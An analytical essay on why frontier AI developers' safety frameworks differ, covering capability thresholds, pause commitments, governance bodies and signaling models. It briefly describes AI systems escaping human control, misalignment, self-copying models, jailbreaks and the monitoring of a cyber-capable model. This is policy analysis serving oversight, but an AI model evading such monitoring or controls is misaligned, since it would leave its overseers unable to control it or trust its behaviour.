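# Why AI developers' safety frameworks differ: deliberate policy alternatives or strategic signaling

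## What the safety frameworks are and where they differ

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will find and manage the most severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with making a biological weapon, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. All three are frontier developers, which train models at or near the most capable level. They began writing frameworks voluntarily, but California law now requires large frontier developers to publish one.

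The frameworks have common origins and share much of their vocabulary, but they differ on which abilities count as dangerous, when the company will stop, and who decides. The reasons for these differences matter most to people who want to learn from the frameworks, including lawmakers. If two companies thought hard about the same problem and settled on different rules, observers can see which rule works better. They may learn much less from the comparison if one company wrote its rule mainly to look good or copied it in a hurry.

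### One threshold and what follows from it

Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Safeguards are any measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as blocking misuse, protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, or monitoring its behavior.

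OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra in the summer of 2026 is a good example because the company described the steps publicly as it took them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if it could create a new kind of threat without a ready precedent. OpenAI must then also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

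A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might meet this threshold. It began monitoring all uses of Astra that involved tools, including those outside training and testing. It also applied its strictest security rules to work on Astra, which paused a significant number of research jobs until engineers could move them to a hardened setup. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

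So the developer describes a danger, tests for it, judges the results and then adds protection. Even in this fairly clear case, OpenAI was reacting not only to the threshold but also to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. It wrote that it now needed an approach that extended beyond the existing framework.

### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the framework paired levels of capability with required safeguards and included a pause commitment, a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI published its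 first framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind was the third developer to publish one, on May 17, 2024 (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*).

That same month, governments and companies met at the AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish their own frameworks. Four more signed later. Most of the remaining frameworks appeared in 2025, and by December of that year METR had listed twelve.

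Companies that wrote their frameworks later had earlier ones to work from. Anthropic's stated goal was to offer an example that others might draw on when writing their own policies (Anthropic, 2026). A footnote in Google's current framework points to Anthropic's policy updates, OpenAI's framework and METR's work as part of the discussion behind it. This rules out the simple explanation that the frameworks differ because the companies didn't know what the others had written. It doesn't show that they chose each difference, since a team can read a rival's policy closely and still end up with different wording for mundane reasons.

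### How much they have in common

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the twelve frameworks by dividing a framework into nine parts and recording which companies include each one.

| Part of a framework | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
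| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that tries to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |
| Stated timing or frequency of testing | 9 |
| Accountability mechanisms | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |

All twelve companies include accountability, but METR defines it broadly enough to cover intentions to set up internal and external oversight. A company with an internal review process and a company with an independent trust can therefore both meet the definition. Companies can also satisfy the three parts that every framework contains in very different ways. They agree less on clauses that might set them back in a specific way, such as by delaying a model.

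In the two rows on halting, six of the twelve companies set conditions for stopping both development and deployment: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Amazon, xAI and the South Korean company Naver set them for deployment only. Surprisingly, the coding company Magic and the chipmaker NVIDIA set them for development only, so the companies that would stop development are not a subset of those that would stop deployment. Cohere sets neither.

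The frameworks differ partly because they cover different risks. NVIDIA and Cohere focus largely on risks in particular fields of use, and Cohere's list includes discriminatory outputs and insecure code. The lack of a bioweapons threshold there means less than it would in a framework devoted entirely to catastrophic risks. The frameworks also differ in how they specify abilities. xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmark scores, while most of the others use verbal descriptions.

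METR's figure of eight for halting development is based on the framework versions available in December 2025, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic rewrote that policy two months later, changing the pause commitment in particular, so the figure would need rechecking before anyone used it for 2026.

### Which versions apply in December 2026

People often compare frameworks from memory, or from whichever edition got the most press coverage, so it helps to fix the versions.

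| Developer | Framework | Newest known version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 15, 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, April 17, 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | as METR listed it in December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | as METR listed it in December 2025 |
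| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | as METR listed it in December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | as METR listed it in December 2025 |

The first three rows are reliable enough to use. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind's listed edition was still its newest in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). The company's testing is consistent with that. Version 3.1 added a lower tier of thresholds for significant but not severe harm, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, includes assessments against both tiers.

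In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices line up with legal requirements in California and the European Union. Microsoft uses the same name for its own policy. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation, and OpenAI applied it to Astra in September. Comparing OpenAI with the other developers therefore means using the Preparedness Framework, which dates from early 2025 and which OpenAI announced in August that it would revise.

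The entries for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are a year old. Any of the four companies may have revised its framework since then, so it is safest to treat the entries as describing the frameworks as of December 2025.

### Three places where they diverge

The differences that matter most fall under thresholds, pause commitments and governance bodies.

The companies differ in which dangers they set thresholds for. According to METR's list, Meta covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind covers those plus nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend). When two companies cover the same danger, they often word the threshold differently.

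Pause commitments have changed over time as well as varying between companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic declines to promise that it will follow the industry recommendations on its own, but it does promise to follow them in some situations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This promise is a competitor clause, a provision that ties a developer's obligations to what its rivals do. A company can also do more than it has promised. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported in November that Anthropic had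 paused general release of new advanced models, some months after it clarified in its policy that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

A governance body is the officer, committee, board or trust that a framework names to decide, advise or oversee. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that approves its accounts of how severe harm could come about. Anthropic lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves the decision to an unnamed "appropriate governance function". One commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that governance section thin. Google may have a capable committee, but an outsider can't tell from the framework who sits on it or whether it could refuse a launch.

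### Four explanations

There are three main accounts of why the frameworks differ, and a fourth that deserves more attention than it usually gets.

- **Deliberate policy alternatives.** The companies faced the same uncertain problem, reached different considered views about how to handle it, and wrote those views into their frameworks.
- **Commercial and reputational signaling.** The companies wrote their clauses partly to change what customers, investors, employees and regulators believe about them, and the clauses differ because the companies want to be known for different things.
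- **Competition toward the least demanding terms.** No company wants to bear costs that its rivals escape, so each one loosens its terms or makes them conditional, and the differences left over reflect how far each has gone.
- **Unplanned differences.** Many variations come from who drafted the text, when they wrote it, what procedures the company already had, and ambiguities that nobody noticed.

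These accounts compete less than they seem to, because each can be right about a different company or a different clause. Anthropic's 2026 policy has examples of both careful choice and accident. The company explained at length why it had split its own plans from its industry-wide recommendations: if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. Someone plainly thought about that clause. (Whether the reasoning is sound, or convenient, or both, is a separate matter.)

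The same rewrite also included a loosely worded threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Readers pointed out that Anthropic's phrase about compressing two years of progress into one could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive, which need not double the rate of progress. Anthropic settled on the first meaning in April 2026. An outsider comparing the February text with a rival's might have mistaken the unclear wording for a difference in policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic announced it had met this threshold, basing the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models.

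A clause in a safety framework can be useful even if the company adopted it out of self-interest. Suppose a company gives a trust real power over its safety reviews only because this reassures large customers. Outsiders can still watch whether the trust ever orders a review the company didn't want, and another company or a legislature could learn from the result. Sincerity doesn't guarantee usefulness either. A company might choose a threshold after months of honest argument and then publish so little about its tests that nobody outside can tell whether the threshold did any good.

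## The case that the differences are deliberate policy alternatives

Before most safety frameworks existed, the people who came up with the concept wrote that they hoped companies would try different versions. So companies didn't invent the idea of trying different versions later to defend their own policies.

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea for responsible scaling policies, which is METR and Anthropic's name for these frameworks. He is not a neutral source, because he later joined Anthropic, led the 2026 rewrite of its policy, and is married to the company's president. But he knows what the designers wanted, and he has described three original goals. The policies would push companies to work hard on safeguards, because missing a public target is embarrassing. They would let lawmakers see which practices worked before writing them into law. And they would help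 companies and governments agree on which AI abilities were dangerous. A long voluntary pause in AI development was not one of the main goals.

The testbed goal is what makes the differences valuable. Karnofsky's reasoning was partly political. He argued that a legislature could more easily require a safeguard that several large developers already used. If the public wanted strong regulation, lawmakers could treat voluntary practice as a minimum and add to it; otherwise, voluntary practice might be the best anyone could get.

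### What the designers proposed

METR, then called ARC Evals, made a similar case at the time. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), it predicted that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within months. Outsiders would compare and criticize the policies, while the developers worked out the practical details by following their own rules. Eventually, regulators would have several policies that had been tested in practice to draw on, and experienced people to hire. METR didn't expect regulators to copy the policies, since it thought outsiders would want higher standards than companies had set for themselves.

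METR also wrote that it had designed the policies for companies, not policymakers. A legislature can still learn from a rule that a company wrote for its own use. But this focus on companies may explain why the proposal had no common way to measure results, which anyone planning an experiment would have wanted from the start.

Karnofsky set out the idea more fully in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment combines a capability threshold, the safeguards it calls for and a promise to delay the model if those safeguards aren't ready. In his main example, the "if" is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The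 "then" is that the company may release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting that advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them.

Two companies could agree on all of this and still disagree about how to test for the ability. One might run a laboratory study in which novices attempt similar tasks with a harmless substitute. Another might have a human expert play the part of a future model, answering novices' questions over Slack, to find out where they most need help. The cheapest option is to test the model with questions about biology. Karnofsky hoped that developers would try several approaches and discover which were practical. On this view, the frameworks differ because the companies are pursuing the same aim in competing ways.

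Later that year, Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) compared the commitments to a "minimum viable product", the rough first version that a technology company releases to learn from. He thought critics should worry less about rigor and more about whether companies revised their frameworks often and resolved the open questions they had listed. Anthropic's nine versions look better than OpenAI's two on frequency of revision, but the number of revisions doesn't show whether a company is learning or just loosening its rules.

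### What makes a difference informative

The best-known defense of policy experiments is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in a 1932 U.S. Supreme Court case. The Court struck down Oklahoma's requirement that anyone who wanted to make and sell ice get a certificate from the state. Brandeis argued that a state could act as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

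That condition is a poor fit for AI companies. If Oklahoma's rule failed, the harm was that Oklahomans paid too much for ice, but if a developer's security rule fails and someone steals a model that can help make a biological weapon, the victims could be anywhere. Brandeis was also thinking of a state whose citizens had chosen the experiment, and most of the people an AI company puts at risk have made no such choice. Outsiders can still learn from the differences between companies, but waiting for a rule to fail is a dangerous way to do it.

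The psychologist Donald Campbell was stricter about what counts as learning. *Reforms as Experiments* (Campbell, 1969) uses the example of Connecticut's crackdown on speeding, which followed a record number of traffic deaths in 1955. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 the next year, and the governor credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. Campbell pointed out that deaths had always varied from year to year, and that they would probably have fallen anyway after such a bad year. He concluded that the crackdown did some good, but that the governor's comparison was much weaker evidence than it looked.

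Campbell thought such a comparison was stronger when it included similar places under independent management. Frontier developers fit that description fairly well, since they build similar products at the same time under separate leadership.

He also distinguished between "trapped" and "experimental" administrators. Trapped administrators have promised that their reform will work, so they can't risk finding out that it doesn't. Experimental administrators have promised to keep working on the problem, so they can drop a policy that fails and try another. A company that calls its framework a living document is at least claiming to be the experimental kind.

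The scholars Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin later described what they call experimentalist governance, which is closer to the testbed idea. A central body and local units agree on broad goals, and the local units choose their own methods. In return, they report their results and accept review by their peers, and everyone revises the goals based on what they learn. The early AI frameworks let companies choose their methods but did not require them to report on a common basis.

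Four things should be true, then, for a difference between two companies' rules to teach anyone much. Each company should have stated what it expects its rule to achieve. The rules should lead the companies to act differently, not just use different words. Observers should be able to measure the outcome the same way at both companies. And the companies should publish what happened in enough detail for others to check. AcaWiki's *The Experimenting Society*, a summary of another of Campbell's works, describes his call for open evaluation records that outsiders could audit and reanalyze.

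A company that changes its own rule and sees what happens is doing what Connecticut did. That can be useful, but it mostly shows whether the new rule suits that company better than the old one. Comparing companies could show more, but only if someone sets the comparison up well. METR hoped for variety between companies, but no one, including METR, planned which company would try what.

### How the frameworks measure up

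Companies have usually explained what their frameworks are for, but less often why their own version should work better than a rival's. Karnofsky noted that Google DeepMind called its first framework exploratory, that OpenAI labeled its own a beta and described its thresholds as speculative, and that Anthropic called its policy a current best guess. From these descriptions, the frameworks sound like early drafts of one idea rather than competing theories.

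In their early frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI specified in advance which safeguards each level of danger required, while Google DeepMind listed possible safeguards and left itself to choose among them case by case. Comparing the two approaches would have been a good test of whether committing in advance leads to better protection than deciding at the time. But according to the Carnegie Endowment paper, Google DeepMind planned to match safeguards to thresholds in a later version. It saw the difference as a gap to fill, not as an argument for flexibility.

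It is harder to say whether different rules lead companies to act differently. Anthropic reports that some other companies now use classifiers against biological weapons similar to its own. These are separate AI systems that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. The other companies may have adopted them after seeing that they worked, as the testbed idea predicts, but if they would have built them anyway, the differences between the frameworks mattered little. Settling this would require knowing when and why each company started work on its classifiers.

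The frameworks do worst on comparable outcomes, because the companies share no measure for reporting them. Catastrophes are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence of whose rules are better. Even deciding whether a model is dangerous has proved difficult. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

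Observers could instead measure more immediate outcomes, such as how long the same outside team needs to get forbidden biological advice out of each company's model, or how many weeks pass between a company reaching a threshold and having its safeguards running. Other companies could also publish figures comparable to OpenAI's for the computing power used to monitor Astra, though lawmakers would also want to know how much protection the monitoring provides.

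Developers' safety reporting has improved. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and grades its own progress toward safety goals it has made public. Since July 2026, its policy has also required it to disclose, at a high level, when it has removed material from the public version of a report. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each choose their own format, so readers can learn a lot about all three but may still struggle to compare them.

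### Anthropic's changelog

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the best evidence that a developer has learned from using a framework. It lists what Anthropic changed in each version since 2023, usually with a reason.

The most useful entry, from October 2024, concerns how often Anthropic tests its models. The policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines raw computing power with gains in efficiency, or after three months' worth of smaller improvements to an already trained model. Anthropic extended the three months to six because teams were running tests so often that they had too little time to make them thorough or to improve their methods. An outsider writing the rule might well have assumed that more frequent testing was safer.

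In the same revision, Anthropic removed several numbers. It had required its testers to use 1% of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities, and to keep a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the point of danger. It found that new research could make such details obsolete, and concluded that nobody yet knew how large the buffer should be. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to keep approving them. The company must now make a positive case that a model is far enough from a threshold.

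Anthropic gradually came to treat safeguards the same way. Earlier versions of its policy listed the controls that each level of danger required. Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future models, and instead describes what a developer should be able to argue about its risks and which attackers the argument should cover. Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore seem to have started with opposite approaches. Anthropic's move toward flexibility after trying fixed lists is closer to a real policy finding than anything in the early frameworks.

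Another entry shows how easily outsiders comparing developers' policies can mistake a placeholder for a settled rule. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. It then decided that the ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't need those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing.

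The changelog suggests that Anthropic was paying attention, but it gives Anthropic's conclusions without much data. Anthropic doesn't report how much time the frequent testing took, and no later entry records whether testing improved after the interval doubled. Campbell harshly criticized evaluations that rely on participants' testimonials, and here the people who found the old rule burdensome also judged it.

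Many of the changes also made the policy easier to comply with. In May 2025, the same month it first put one of its security standards into effect, Anthropic narrowed that standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skills to steal a model. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of users, who were more likely to get around a model's restrictions than to get hold of stolen weights, and that only a few employees could carry out such a theft. These reasons were sensible, though a company that only wanted an easier target might have made the same change at the same time. But Anthropic also expanded the policy, adding a threshold in October 2024 for models that speed up AI research and another in March 2025 for models that help moderately resourced state weapons programs.

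Even if flexible rules work better, they are harder for outsiders to check and compare. An outsider can easily tell whether a company met a three-month deadline, but assessing whether it has made a strong argument takes expertise and judgment. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

### Whether the policy changed what Anthropic did

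Karnofsky's best example of the policy working is resistance to jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get a model to break its own rules. He believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks for certain dangerous uses, mainly chemical and biological weapons, much better than they would have without something like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers that block dangerous requests largely because the policy pressured them to. The policy also helped settle arguments inside the company. Someone had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep them cheap to run, handle complaints when they blocked harmless requests, and decide which customers to exempt. These jobs fell to different departments with other priorities, and a public commitment gave them all a reason to cooperate.

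Anthropic makes the same claim about its classifiers, and adds that it put this level of safeguards in place at reasonable cost. The claim is plausible because Anthropic explains how the policy had its effect, which the Connecticut governor did not do. But everyone making the claim works for Anthropic, and nobody can observe what the company would have done without the policy. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether this much jailbreak resistance was worth the effort.

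Karnofsky's verdict on security is more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security faster and to concentrate on protecting model weights. One of the main measures was to limit how quickly data can leave the company's network, which slows any attempt to copy out something as large as a model. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that it drew effort away from ordinary security improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. People at Anthropic also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection even against technically sophisticated employees with authorized access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required much less, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met that lower bar without the new limits.

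If Karnofsky is right, lawmakers can learn that a public target can get a large company to finish a job involving many departments, but can also steer people toward whatever the target happens to name. He has concluded that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, which is partly why he supported the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's framework, which dropped the company's unconditional commitment to pause.

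### Objections and replies

The obvious objection is that each company chose its own rules, whereas a proper experiment would have assigned them at random. If the company with the strictest framework had the fewest serious incidents, the framework might be the reason, or cautious people might both write strict frameworks and run safer companies.

Campbell preferred random assignment but didn't insist on it. He thought critics should offer a plausible rival explanation, not merely point out that one could exist, and that researchers should then check it. Researchers studying AI companies could look at whether a company was already taking a precaution before it wrote the rule requiring it, and at what changed when a company altered a rule but kept most of the same staff. This is only a partial reply, because caution among the staff is a plausible rival explanation and there are only a handful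 of frontier developers to compare.

The Connecticut problem applies here too, because OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra partly in response to a security incident. If the following months were quieter, that would be weak evidence that the new controls worked, since quieter months often follow a bad one.

Companies also change many clauses at once. Anthropic's October 2024 entry describes eleven notable changes, and the company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. If its risk assessments then got better, nobody could say which change was responsible. But some later revisions are much narrower. The April 29, 2026 revision only expanded the Long-Term Benefit Trust's role in outside reviews and required the company to brief the Trust regularly. Observers can follow the effects of a change that narrow even without another company for comparison.

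The lack of a common measure is harder to answer. Karnofsky now puts more weight on comparing the reports companies publish under their policies than on comparing the policies themselves. If several developers published risk reports like Anthropic's, readers could at least see who had looked hardest for problems. Someone would still have to judge the reports, and a company that looked harder might well report more problems and appear less safe.

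Lawmakers have already drawn on the frameworks. In 2024 Karnofsky guessed that governments might be ready to base regulations on tested commitments in about two years, and some acted sooner. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how New York followed California in 2025 with a similar law on frameworks. The European Union's code of practice asks for more detail, including at least one level of danger that no current model has reached. But these rules mostly adopt what the frameworks have in common. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, none settles whether a company should list its safeguards in advance or argue for them case by case. The testbed has persuaded lawmakers that developers should have frameworks, but so far it hasn't shown which kind is best.

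### What would count against this view

The most direct evidence against the view that the differences are deliberate would come from inside the companies. If drafts or former employees' accounts showed that nobody had discussed a clause before the company published it, the clause would not be a deliberate policy alternative. Outsiders rarely see such evidence, so they have to rely on the companies' public behavior.

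The view that the differences are deliberate policy alternatives would be weaker if companies gave reasons for them only after a rule had become burdensome, if nearly all their revisions made the rules less burdensome, or if they never checked whether a change had worked. Anthropic's changelog gives some support to the last of these objections, since it doesn't record what happened to testing after 2024.

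The most telling evidence would be companies with different rules doing the same thing in the same situation. Anthropic has already announced that it met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach their own thresholds and all three companies respond in much the same way, the differences between their frameworks probably never mattered much.

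## The case that the differences are commercial and reputational signals

Differences between safety frameworks can affect companies' reputations even if they never change what the companies do. A bank choosing an AI supplier, a researcher with two job offers and a senator drafting a bill would all like to know which developers are careful. They can't see much of what happens inside a developer, so they rely on what is public, and a published safety framework is one of the most visible parts of safety work. On the signaling view, companies know this and write their clauses partly for these readers.

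In the harshest version of this view, the frameworks are advertising. After Anthropic loosened its policy in 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at an independent research group, argued in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. But companies can also signal honestly, and economists have a fairly precise account of when an audience should believe them.

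### When a promise is informative

An employer usually can't tell how productive an applicant will be until some time after hiring them. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed, in a simple model, how education could help the employer choose even if it doesn't make anyone more productive. Suppose half the applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the other half are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1, in money and effort, and the more productive ones half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant would have to spend 1.5 to earn an extra 1, so they don't get the education. A more productive applicant would spend only 0.75, so they do. The employer then finds that the educated workers are more productive and keeps paying them more.

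Education works as a signal because it is harder for weaker applicants to get. If it were equally hard for everyone, all the applicants would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Likewise, observers can learn which companies are careful from a safety promise only if less careful companies would find the promise too expensive to make.

The model also implies that any education requirement between 1 and 2 units would have sorted the applicants just as well as 1.5. This is awkward for lawmakers, because if a company picks a strict capability threshold to show that it is careful, observers may correctly conclude that it is careful without learning whether the threshold is in the right place.

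Signaling can also be wasteful. If the employer ignored education, everyone would earn the average, 1.5. With signaling, the more productive applicants are left with 1.25 after paying for their education and the less productive ones earn 1, so both groups are worse off. Safety promises may be less wasteful, because a safeguard can protect people whatever the company's reason for building it.

Spence adds that someone getting an education "need not think of himself as signaling". Likewise, the people who draft a framework might believe in every clause, while their bosses approve the strict clauses because they help with sales.

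### A pause promise in numbers

The same reasoning applies to a pause commitment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company gains trust worth 10 by promising to pause. Honoring the promise would cost a careful company 40 and a careless one 200, because the careless company's safeguards are further behind and it would have to stay paused for longer. If there is a 10% chance that the promise ever binds, meaning that a model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready, the expected cost is 4 for the careful company and 20 for the careless one. Only the careful company gains by promising, so observers can infer from a promise that the company is careful.

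Now suppose there is a 60% chance that a company can drop the promise without penalty just before it binds, perhaps because few people read revised frameworks. It then has to honor the promise only 4% of the time, and the expected costs fall to 1.6 and 8. Both are less than 10, so both companies promise, and observers can't tell which one is careful.

A penalty for dropping the promise can restore the signal. If dropping it costs a company 50 in lost trust, the careful company would rather pause, which costs it only 40. Its expected cost goes back up to 4, and it still promises. The careless company would still drop the promise if it could, since pausing would cost it 200, but its expected cost rises to 11, so promising is no longer worth it.

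| Situation | Expected cost, careful company | Expected cost, careless company | Who promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way to drop the promise | 4 | 20 | Careful only |
| 60% chance of dropping it freely | 1.6 | 8 | Both |
| 60% chance of dropping it, penalty of 20 | 2.8 | 9.2 | Both |
| 60% chance of dropping it, penalty of 50 | 4 | 11 | Careful only |

The penalty has to be more than about 33 to keep the careless company from promising. Mild embarrassment wouldn't be enough.

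The chance that the promise will bind also matters. If it were 4%, the careless company would promise even with no way out, because its expected cost would be only 8. This may describe the earliest frameworks, which companies wrote when the capabilities that would trigger a pause seemed far off. If the chance were 30%, even the careful company's expected cost would be 12, and neither company would promise. So when a company withdraws a pause commitment as dangerous models get closer, as Anthropic did with its unconditional one, observers can't safely conclude that it was careless all along.

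The example also assumes that the audience always rewards the promise with 10. In Spence's model, employers learn from experience. If observers learned that careless companies were making the promise too, they would value it less, and in the case with a free exit the careless company would stop promising once the reward fell below 8. But while an employer eventually finds out how good a worker is, people who trust an AI company may never find out how careful it was, since even a careless company will probably get through most years without a catastrophe. An uninformative promise could therefore keep earning trust for a long time.

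### Who is watching, and what they can offer

A developer that seems careful can win contracts from customers, attract recruits, and raise money from investors on better terms. Legislators can leave it alone or write a law that resembles what it already does.

These audiences don't all want the same thing. A hospital may like a supplier that promises to hold back a dangerous model, while an investor may see only months of lost sales. On the signaling view, the frameworks differ because companies rely on different audiences and have different reputations to protect, so a clause that benefits one company overall may only hurt another.

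A company that limits how its technology is used may win over some recruits but lose business with the U.S. government, which is both a large customer and a potential regulator. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a national security directive in June required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Some policy experts saw the directive as a response to a legal fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

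Someone also has to penalize a company for breaking its promise, and a company acting alone is weakest on this point. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) reviews research on voluntary environmental programs, in which companies agree to do more than the law requires. It argues that people may not believe a single company's pledge because they often can't observe its performance and it may break its word. A shared program can be more credible, since its rules are harder for any one company to change. But even a program's organizers may build a reputation for strict standards and then quietly weaken them, because reputations change slowly. The review lists outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions as the main defenses against companies that join and then break the rules.

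Each AI developer writes its own framework and can usually revise it without outside approval. But unlike Spence's job applicants, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signaling, developers release models year after year to many of the same customers, so they have a reputation to lose. The loss would probably be larger for a company that has attracted staff and clients by being cautious. A pause clause from that company could therefore be more informative than an identically worded one from a rival whose customers never expected it to pause.

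### Four ways to make a signal costly

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies these ideas to AI. It is mainly about how governments and companies can avoid misreading each other's intentions. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that the sender cannot back down from without political, reputational or financial loss, and describes four types, which differ in when the sender incurs the loss.

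| Type | When the sender pays | One of CSET's AI examples | Possible equivalent at a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public commitment | Public commitments to test AI models | A published pause commitment |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities | A secure site for testing dangerous models |
| Installment costs | Over time | Long-running verification of AI systems | Monitoring every use of a risky model |
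| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to earn it back | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily | Misuse filters that later help win customers |

Most of what a company writes in a framework is an attempt to tie its hands, a type of signal that works only if people notice when the company breaks its word. The other three types involve spending, which is harder to fake. The computing power that OpenAI spends on monitoring Astra is probably better evidence of seriousness to outsiders than a written promise to monitor it.

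One of CSET's three case studies covers how companies released large language models. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it published a system card, a document about the model's risks and the company's precautions. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. CSET thought the delay made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible, because Anthropic gave up possible revenue it couldn't recover. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was not praising her own company.

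Spence's test is stricter than CSET's definition, though. A careful company must lose less by delaying than a careless one would, and that is hard to establish from outside. A company might hold a product back because it is cautious, or because the product isn't ready and it loses little by waiting. The delay alone therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic acted for the reasons CSET credited it with, though it may well have.

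University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how, in April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could get a head start. Holding back a model can be very expensive, because developers make much of their money from a new model in the few months before competitors catch up. It is also a way for a developer to tell everyone how powerful the model is.

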